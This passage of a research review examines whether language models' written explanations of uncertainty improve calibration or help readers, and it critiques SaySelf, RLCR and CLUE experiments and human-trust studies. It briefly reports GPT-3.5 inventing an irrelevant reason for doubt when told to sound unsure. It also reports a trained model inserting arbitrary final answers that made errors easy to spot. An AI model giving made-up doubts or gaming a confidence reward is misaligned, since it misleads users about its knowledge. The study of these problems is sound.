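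The tables therefore probably contain ordinary ECE, and the formula is probably a misprint. If so, the metric does not reward overconfidence, but SaySelf's stated confidence is off by about 34 percentage points on average, which is poor calibration.

### A comparison model that learned nothing

The drop in AUROC is hard to accept as strong evidence for the explanations. Without them, the model's scores were no better than random on every test set. But when Xu and colleagues removed both the explanations and the scores from the supervised stage, AUROC was higher on all six sets than when they removed the explanations alone.

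These are averages over the six sets. The last row is the baseline that learned to state its self-consistency score:

| Supervised stage | Reinforcement learning | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, explanation and score | Squared reward | 0.34 | 0.67 | 58% |
| Answer, explanation and score | None | 0.36 | 0.60 | 57% |
| Answer, explanation and score | Simple reward | 0.42 | 0.51 | 60% |
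| Answer and score | Squared reward | 0.40 | 0.48 | 52% |
| Answer only | Squared reward | 0.43 | 0.58 | 47% |
| Self-consistency score | None | 0.41 | 0.53 | 49% |

Teaching the model to state scores as well made the scores less informative here, whereas it would at worst have had no effect if only the explanations mattered. The supervised stage may have trained the model to state a few similar numbers, which reinforcement learning could not undo. CalibSFT addresses this problem. A model without that training might start with more varied scores. Explanations could prevent the problem by putting different text before the score in each example, but then they would help by making training easier, and their content might not matter.

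A fault in the set-up would explain the result equally well. Other groups have trained models to give scores without explanations and got good results. *Rewarding Doubt*, for example, raised the AUROC of a similar-sized model from 0.59 to 0.86 on trivia questions. The score-only model here stayed at 0.48 after training with a proper scoring rule, so it failed to learn something that such models can learn, and the gap between 0.67 and 0.48 exaggerates the value of the explanations.

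A fairer estimate leaves out reinforcement learning. With the supervised stage alone, AUROC was 0.60 with explanations, compared with 0.53 for the baseline trained on self-consistency scores. The advantage is modest, and the baseline's training data may have differed in other ways. Explanations alone were not enough. When the model wrote them but was trained with the simple reward, which favours extreme confidence, its AUROC was 0.51.

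SaySelf's explanations also indicate how likely each answer is, separately from the confidence score. The prompt asks GPT-4 to include each answer's share of the samples, and in the published examples these shares appear as phrases such as "a strong possibility". A model trained on this text therefore learns both the rival answers and how likely each one is. Removing the explanation removes both, so the ablation can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the extra likelihoods. Xu and colleagues report these ablations only for Mistral-7B.

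### Reward and analysis in RLCR

RLCR differs from ordinary reasoning training in two ways. Its reward depends on the stated confidence, and its prompt asks for an analysis of possible errors before the score. Damani and colleagues separated the two by running the model from each kind of training both with and without the analysis:

| Training | Analysis | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: Brier | HotpotQA: tokens | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: Brier |
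|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.23 | 113 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.34 | 0.35 | 224 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary | No | 0.37 | 0.37 | 92 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The reward accounted for most of the reduction in ECE. On HotpotQA, the reward alone reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.09, and adding the analysis reduced it to 0.03. Adding an analysis to the ordinary model reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. On the other datasets too, the reward alone produced about four-fifths of the total improvement. The analysis had little effect on accuracy but more than doubled the length of RLCR's responses on HotpotQA.

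The Brier score leads to a different conclusion. RLCR without the analysis got 61.7% of HotpotQA right. Stating 62% for every answer at that accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. RLCR scored 0.23 without the analysis, which is hardly better, and 0.21 with it. On the other datasets, constant confidence would score about 0.25, and RLCR scored 0.26 without the analysis and 0.21 with it. The reward seems to have taught the model roughly how often it is right, and the analysis seems to have helped it identify which answers to doubt. AUROC would test this directly, but Damani and colleagues don't report it for either version.

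Both comparisons have the same weakness. The researchers added or removed the analysis only after training. RLCR's model had always written an analysis before its score, so it had no practice giving a score without one. The ordinary model had never been rewarded for writing a good analysis. A model trained with RLCR's reward but no analysis might do better than 0.09, and *Rewarding Doubt* reached an ECE of 0.02 on trivia without an analysis.

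Damani and colleagues trained one model that way, on a toy problem. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to guess the next draw. Its ECE was 0.02 with no analysis. But the problem is much easier than a real question because the model can estimate its chances by counting the draws.

On real questions, averaging the scores from several analyses of the same answer improved calibration only slightly, because the score hardly changed between analyses. So the score probably depends mainly on the question, the reasoning and the answer, and only a little on which doubts the model writes down.

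### More specific analyses

If the content of the text matters, better text should give better scores. Damani and colleagues provide a test on maths, where they fine-tuned the model on DeepSeek-R1's more specific analyses before applying RLCR. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78, and ECE fell from 0.10 to 0.08. This is the largest AUROC gain linked to text quality in the RLCR experiments.

The prompt for DeepSeek-R1 asked it to check the solution step by step, in at least 300 characters, and to mention any ambiguous or uncertain step. A model that learns to proofread in this way may find a mistake, such as a wrong sign, and so gain information it did not have when it wrote the answer.

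But a model can also get this information without writing anything. A separate classifier of the same size, which read only the problem and the solution, also had an AUROC of 0.78 on maths. The written check removed the need for this second model.

On datasets other than maths, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.66, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model had started to put arbitrary numbers in its final answer, even when its reasoning had reached the right one. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to raised accuracy to 49.8% and lowered AUROC to 0.62. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from nonsensical answers that were easy to recognise as wrong.

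### Classifiers that read the analysis

A model could choose a score without using the analysis it wrote. Damani and colleagues therefore tested whether the text contains useful information about correctness. They trained one set of classifiers to predict correctness from the ordinary model's outputs, which include no analysis, and another set from RLCR's outputs, which include the analysis but had the stated confidence removed. Each set had classifiers with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

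The smaller classifiers had better Brier scores and ECE when they could read the analysis. At 7 billion parameters, classifiers with and without the analysis did about equally well. The researchers conclude that a sufficiently capable classifier can infer the information in the analysis from the solution alone, while a weaker one benefits from having the doubts written out.

That explanation is plausible, but the design allows others. The two sets of classifiers use outputs from different models, and RLCR's reasoning may contain more doubt than the ordinary model's even before the analysis begins. Deleting the number also leaves other signs of confidence in the text. If an analysis ends with "I see no serious problems", a small classifier can learn to associate that phrase with right answers without using any of the reasons. A cleaner test would train one classifier on RLCR's full outputs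 and another on the same outputs with the analysis removed.

If the researchers' conclusion is right, written explanations should become less useful as models improve. A 7-billion-parameter classifier, small by current standards, already gained almost nothing from the text.

### Longer instructions and lists of rivals

More detailed instructions for RLCR's text brought no improvement in two sets of experiments. The method has a short prompt that just asks for an analysis, and a long one that asks for specific uncertainties and alternative approaches and tells the model not to suggest corrections. Damani and colleagues used the long prompt on HotpotQA but found that it brought no extra benefit on maths. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, also saw no improvement from the long prompt in their own experiments.

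What did help was a different task. They asked the model to propose up to four possible answers, including "None of the above", and to give each a confidence so that the numbers add up to 1. The answer with the highest number becomes the final answer. In the comparison prompt, the model reasons about one answer and states one confidence. These are the averages for HotpotQA and a set of medical cases, without any training:

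| Model | ECE, one score | ECE, several answers | AUROC, one score | AUROC, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.645 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.626 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.679 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.712 | 0.731 |

ECE fell by about half or more, and AUROC rose slightly. Since the model reasons step by step under both prompts, the gain comes from considering several answers at once and dividing the confidence among them.

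Much of that gain comes from requiring the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose a model would otherwise give Letchworth 90% and Welwyn Garden City 60%. Under this requirement, Letchworth can get at most 40% unless the model lowers its estimate for Welwyn Garden City. When Wang and colleagues dropped the requirement, Qwen3 4B's ECE on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.20 to 0.39, close to the 0.43 it had with a single score. When they had a program divide the unrestricted numbers by their total, ECE fell to 0.15, lower than the 0.20 the model reached by itself. GPT-4.1 also did better with the program, with an ECE of 0.11 compared with 0.14 by itself.

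Ranking was slightly better when the model divided the confidence itself. On the same multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 4B's AUROC was 0.67 when it chose the numbers and 0.645 when the program rescaled them. Thinking about how to divide the confidence seems to add a little information that mechanical rescaling doesn't.

Reinforcement learning narrowed the difference between the two prompts. After training with RLCR's reward, Qwen3 4B's ECE on the open-ended questions was 0.25 with a single score and 0.09 with several answers, but its AUROC was almost the same (0.742 and 0.748). On olympiad maths, listing several answers lowered accuracy from 73% to 67% and AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65 before training. A long calculation usually produces one answer, so the model has no natural alternatives to list, but training removed this gap too.

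These lists are related to knowledge-gap explanations, but they give only the options and their likelihoods, not the fact that would decide between them. The researchers measured whether the likelihoods were accurate, but not whether the listed options match the answers the model gives when sampled.

### Confidence recovered from the reasoning

Reasoning written before the answer may matter more than an explanation written after it. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave 270 questions from five datasets to DeepSeek-R1-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and controlled how much it wrote before answering. They either cut the reasoning off or prolonged it by adding the word "Wait" and letting the model continue. The model then gave an answer and a confidence.

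They compared this with drawing ten short answers and measuring how much their meanings varied. Both methods used about 200 tokens per question on average:

| Method | Factual questions: accuracy | Factual questions: AUROC | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
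| Ten sampled answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

The factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning hardly changed accuracy there but made the model much better at identifying its wrong answers. Text can evidently improve a confidence score without improving the answer. The sampled answers still gave the better signal for the same amount of text, especially on maths.

Better ranking did not make the model well calibrated. Across all the questions, a few hundred tokens of reasoning raised accuracy to 63%, while average confidence was about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. Those figures imply an overall average confidence of about 89%, 26 points above the model's accuracy.

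Podolak and Verma then tested whether the confidence was already visible in the reasoning. They gave DeepSeek's reasoning, without its final answer, to GPT-4o mini, which listed the answers the reasoning had considered and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. They took a more even spread of predictions across the options to mean that DeepSeek was more uncertain. When GPT-4o mini read about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for DeepSeek's own confidence.

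They conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty to draw on, and that its score summarises the alternatives it has written down. The experiment doesn't establish that much, for several reasons:

- The prompt told the reader to add the correct answer to the list of options, even if DeepSeek had never mentioned it. When DeepSeek is wrong, this gives the reader an attractive extra option, which could raise the measured uncertainty on just those questions.
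- GPT-4o mini knows many of the facts itself, so some of its hesitation may reflect its own knowledge of the subject.
- Two scores can have the same AUROC and disagree about individual questions. The rank correlation between the reader's uncertainty and DeepSeek's confidence was 0.57, which is a moderate match.

Other evidence suggests that a model has information it doesn't write. In *Rewarding Doubt*, a small classifier that read a model's internal activations ranked answers almost as well as the trained score, and neither needed any reasoning text. An untrained model may need to write out the alternatives before it can give a useful number, but a trained model can apparently get much of the same information without doing so.

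Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the benefit of reasoning levels off. They tested two versions of Qwen3 4B, one trained to reason at length. When both stated a single confidence, the long-reasoning version had a lower Brier score on all five datasets but a lower AUROC on four. It was less overconfident but no better at spotting its errors. The ordinary version already reasoned step by step, whereas the DeepSeek comparison started from no reasoning, so the benefit may come from the first few hundred tokens.

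### How text can help, and how it can only seem to

Writing text before a score gives a model more computation. A score such as "45%" takes one or a few steps to produce, and each token the model writes beforehand adds a pass through the network whose result it can use. Text also makes a possible doubt explicit. Once the model has written "the Howard Centre may be in Welwyn Garden City", it can take that into account when it picks a number.

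Explanations also provide additional supervision during training. An explanation that names both towns and their likelihoods gives the model more information about its uncertainty on a question than "1903, 45%" does. The model could keep the benefit after training even if it never wrote another explanation.

But any text that mentions possible errors may make a model more cautious, whatever its content. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer, which gives an ECE of 0.30. If a paragraph of doubts makes it state 70% for every answer, its ECE falls to 0.10. This helps someone who takes the number at face value, but the AUROC stays at 0.5 because the model still gives right and wrong answers the same score. Subtracting 30 points from every original score would reduce the ECE to 0. RLCR's long prompt includes an instruction to look for possible mistakes,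 so it could easily make the model more cautious in this way.

### Controls that would separate these causes

Researchers could distinguish these causes with a few changes to the experiments they have already run:

| Change | What a continued gain in calibration would mean |
|---|---|
| Replace the explanation with neutral text of equal length | Extra computation is enough |
| Add the same general warning after every answer | A cautious tone is enough |
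| Give the model an explanation from another question before it states its score | The score does not depend on the content |
| Train the model to state the score before the explanation | The benefit comes from training, not from writing first |
| Train on explanations paired with the wrong questions | Extra training text is enough |
| Rescale the scores of the version without text, using separate questions | A simple correction is enough |

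The neutral text could restate the question, since a string of dots would be so unlike the training data that it might confuse the model for unrelated reasons. The researchers should match its length to the explanation's for each question, because a model may write more when it is unsure, and length alone would then indicate its doubt.

It would also be better to swap explanations between two answers to the same question. An explanation about a shopping centre would look absurd after a chemistry question, and a drop in performance might show only that the text was out of place. Suppose a model answers the Howard Centre question with 1903 on one run and 1920 on another, and explains each answer. The researchers could attach the second explanation to the first answer and ask for a new score. If the score moves towards the one the model gave for 1920, it depends on the text. If it doesn't move,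 the model's confidence was fixed before it wrote anything, and the explanation serves only the reader.

SaySelf's explanations should also be tested in two reduced versions. One would keep the rival answers and their likelihoods but remove the sentence that identifies the missing fact. The other would keep the missing fact but remove every phrase about likelihood. If the first version preserves the calibration gain, the explanation helps by giving more detail about likelihoods than the score does, not by identifying the missing fact.

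Every version needs to be trained and tested in the same format, and the comparison should include AUROC, which rescaling can't change. The samples also need to be reasonably large. With 1,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about ±0.03, so a gain of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. With the 270 questions that Podolak and Verma used, the margin is about twice as wide.

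Three of the controls need no new training. Damani and colleagues have released their models, so another group could add neutral text, a fixed warning or a swapped explanation before the score and measure the change in calibration.

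## Do the explanations help the people who read them?

An explanation of what a model does not know could help someone decide when to trust an answer, even if it leaves the model's confidence score unchanged. In that case, the reader's calibration matters, meaning how well they rely on right answers and doubt wrong ones. If a model gets five of ten questions right, a reader who accepts all ten answers or rejects all ten is badly calibrated.

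Researchers have asked people which explanations they prefer and how likely they think an answer is to be right, and have recorded what people do with the answer. Only the last of these shows whether explanations improve people's decisions. Someone can find an explanation helpful because it is clearly written and still accept a wrong answer because of it.

### Ratings of CLUE's explanations

Sun and colleagues tested their CLUE method, which explains a fact-checking model's uncertainty by pointing to conflicts in the evidence, on 12 people recruited online. Each person saw ten claims, each with two pieces of evidence, the model's verdict and its certainty score. For each claim, they ranked three explanations, one from a plain prompt and one from each of two versions of CLUE, on helpfulness, coverage, lack of redundancy, consistency and overall quality. The study used 40 claims, so three people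 ranked the explanations for each claim.

Raters ranked CLUE's explanations first for helpfulness 73% of the time and the plain prompt's 28% of the time. But the 73% seems to combine the two versions of CLUE, and one of those two would come first 67% of the time if people ranked the three explanations at random. CLUE's explanations came first for overall quality 68% of the time. The raters also hardly agreed with each other. Their agreement about helpfulness was below 0.08 in every group, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

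The preference for CLUE is therefore slight at best. The study also did not test decisions; participants were told to judge the quality of the explanations, not the claims. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their explanations with a score or a hedge.

### What readers did with a reason for doubt

The same four researchers measured decisions in a later experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), in which 208 people judged eight claims each. An AI system gave a verdict and a certainty score for each claim, and half of its verdicts were wrong. One group of about 70 people saw only the verdict and the score. Another also saw a CLUE explanation of the score, and the third saw an explanation of the verdict. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window, and then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

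| | Score only | Score and reasons for doubt | Score and reasons for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 71% | 76% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 32% | 39% |
| Opened all the evidence for every claim | 83% | 55% | 57% |
| Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the score alone, but neither kind changed how much they relied on the AI. The three groups made good decisions 69%, 70% and 68% of the time, counting a decision as good if the person used a right verdict or researched a wrong one.

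The groups that saw explanations opened less evidence and made equally good decisions, which could be seen as saving effort. But outside an experiment, where checking usually takes more than one click, people might skip the evidence altogether.

Some explanations gave poor reasons for doubt. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build, and the system judged the claim false with 31% certainty. According to the explanation, one phrase in the evidence contradicted the claim and another agreed with it. Both phrases came from the same sentence, which denied that a professor had ever said this, so they did not really conflict. One participant in this group found the AI "very contradictory and confused" on some claims. Better explanations might have helped more. The ones participants saw also described conflicts in documents, not facts that the model lacked.

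### Longer explanations raise readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured readers' calibration by showing 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation but no score, and asking how likely the answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, readers' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. The models' own probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so much of the information in those probabilities did not reach readers through the explanations.

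In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, whatever their real confidence, and varied the length of the text. The text was a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Readers followed the tone and trusted the "not sure" answers least. They also trusted longer text more, but it did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements).

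This is a concern for knowledge-gap explanations, because adding reasons to a hedge may weaken its effect. The evidence is indirect, though, because the comparison averages over all three tones and much of the added text gave reasons to believe the answer rather than doubt it.

In the experiment, GPT-3.5 also made up a reason for doubt. When asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, it correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When prompted to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might have had different velocities before the collision, which is irrelevant to the question. A reader who doesn't know physics could easily mistake this for a real gap in the model's knowledge.

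Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an honest model by keeping only the ratings where the tone matched the model's actual confidence. Participants' ECE and AUROC improved for all three models, but their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Across the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants got 51% right and the model 52%. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time.

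Those participants could use only their own knowledge and the model's text. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no better answer and nowhere to look for one. The best argument for having a model say what it doesn't know is that this tells readers what to look up, so a fair test has to let them look things up.

### Marked steps, scores and hedges

One experiment did allow this. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, along with links and a search panel. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, a second saw a single score, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted. The fourth saw a diagram that divided the answer into reasoning steps, with a percentage for each. The diagram comes closest to a knowledge-gap explanation because it shows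 which steps are doubtful, although it does not identify a missing fact.

Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no sign of uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%.

The diagram group searched on 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong and on only 16% of those it got right, while the group shown no sign of uncertainty showed no significant difference. A good warning should have this effect, but there were only four questions of each kind, and the AI's wrong answers may have been on questions that people were more likely to search on anyway. Highlighted words had a worse effect, raising agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% without improving accuracy.

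The researchers deliberately did not select the uncertainty figures for quality, and they suspect that overconfident figures limited the benefits. The experiment is therefore better evidence about current displays than about faithful explanations.

Some evidence suggests that hedges affect decisions. Villavicencio and colleagues report that in a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, the hedge "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal version worked less well.

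*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, measured only perceptions. Its 5,151 participants saw chatbot answers with confidence labels, percentages, confident or cautious wording, source information or nothing extra. The additions had small effects on trust and perceived accuracy, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. In interviews by the same researchers, AI users interpreted a percentage in several ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked. An explanation that names the specific doubt, such as "I'm not sure which town the Howard Centre is in", leaves less room for such misreadings.

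The "improvements in human interpretation" mentioned in the abstract of *Adaptive Platt Scaling with Causal Interpretations for Self-Reflective Language Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2025) refer to a regression that people can interpret, not to a test on readers. The method has a model state its confidence, re-examine its answer and state its confidence again. A small regression then combines the two numbers with the subject of the question, so people can see how much each subject lowers the odds of a right answer. For Llama 3.1, a 50% chance of being right would drop to about 12% if the question were about law and 27% if it were about history.

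The main experiments measure calibration on sets of questions, not people's understanding. Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that a chatbot could use the subject effects to warn its users. From such a warning, a reader would learn that the model is weak in law, but not which point of law to check.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no controlled experiment that compares a score, a hedge and a named knowledge gap and measures the decisions people make. Running one would not be difficult. It should use questions that need several facts, and every participant should see the same answers and have a search engine. The groups would differ only in what accompanies each answer:

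- nothing
- a hedge that matches the model's confidence
- a score
- the score and the fact the model is unsure about
- the score and a plausible but wrong fact
- the score and neutral text as long as the explanation

The neutral text would control for the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found. The explanation that doubts the wrong fact matters because it can do harm that a score cannot. Suppose the model answers the Howard Centre question with 1903, and its explanation expresses doubt about when Letchworth was founded. The reader confirms that Letchworth was founded in 1903 and now trusts the wrong answer more, without having checked the location, which was the real problem.

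Some of the answers should be errors that the model repeats in every sample, so its explanations would contain no doubts about them. Readers used to seeing doubts might take their absence as a sign that the answer is right, and end up worse off than if they had never seen an explanation.

The main outcome should be whether the reader's final answer is right. The researchers should also record how long the reader took and what the reader looked up first, since a useful explanation should lead the reader to the right search sooner.

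The experiment would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70% would take about 420 people per group, if each answered eight questions and a person's answers were as correlated with one another as Villavicencio and colleagues assumed when planning their study. That study had 48 people per group, so it could easily have missed a gain of that size.

### Using the gap to search or ask

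Programs can also act on a model's explanation of what it does not know. Xu and colleagues suggested that SaySelf's explanations could prompt a model to call a search tool or ask the user a question. A confidence score can show that a search is worthwhile, but an explanation that names the missing information could also supply the search query.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* tests the first of these uses. A model learns to insert a marker into its reasoning wherever the reasoning seems unreliable. The reward for a right answer is 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer is −2 without the marker and 0 with it. A small classifier then uses the model's activations around the marker to decide whether to search. After training, 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%) went to the search step, compared with 128 of 848 (15%) before.

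Eighty-three percent of the answers the trained system selected for a search were wrong. That figure is less impressive given that the trained model got about 71% of its answers wrong across six datasets. Always searching would catch every error, and roughly 71% of the searches would be for wrong answers. The marker also doesn't indicate what to search for.

Nan and colleagues searched the web for the gaps that models named, and the passages they found made the models more accurate. But they did not compare this with searching for the full question. For the Howard Centre, a search for the full question might well bring up the town anyway. The comparison should use newly written questions, whose answers are not yet online.

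Naming what it does not know could also help a model choose between searching and asking the user. It should search to find out which town the Howard Centre is in, but ask the user if it does not know which Howard Centre they mean. On ConfuseBench, models chose the right next step more often when they wrote out their follow-up question first. Even then, they sometimes asked the user when a search could have answered the question.
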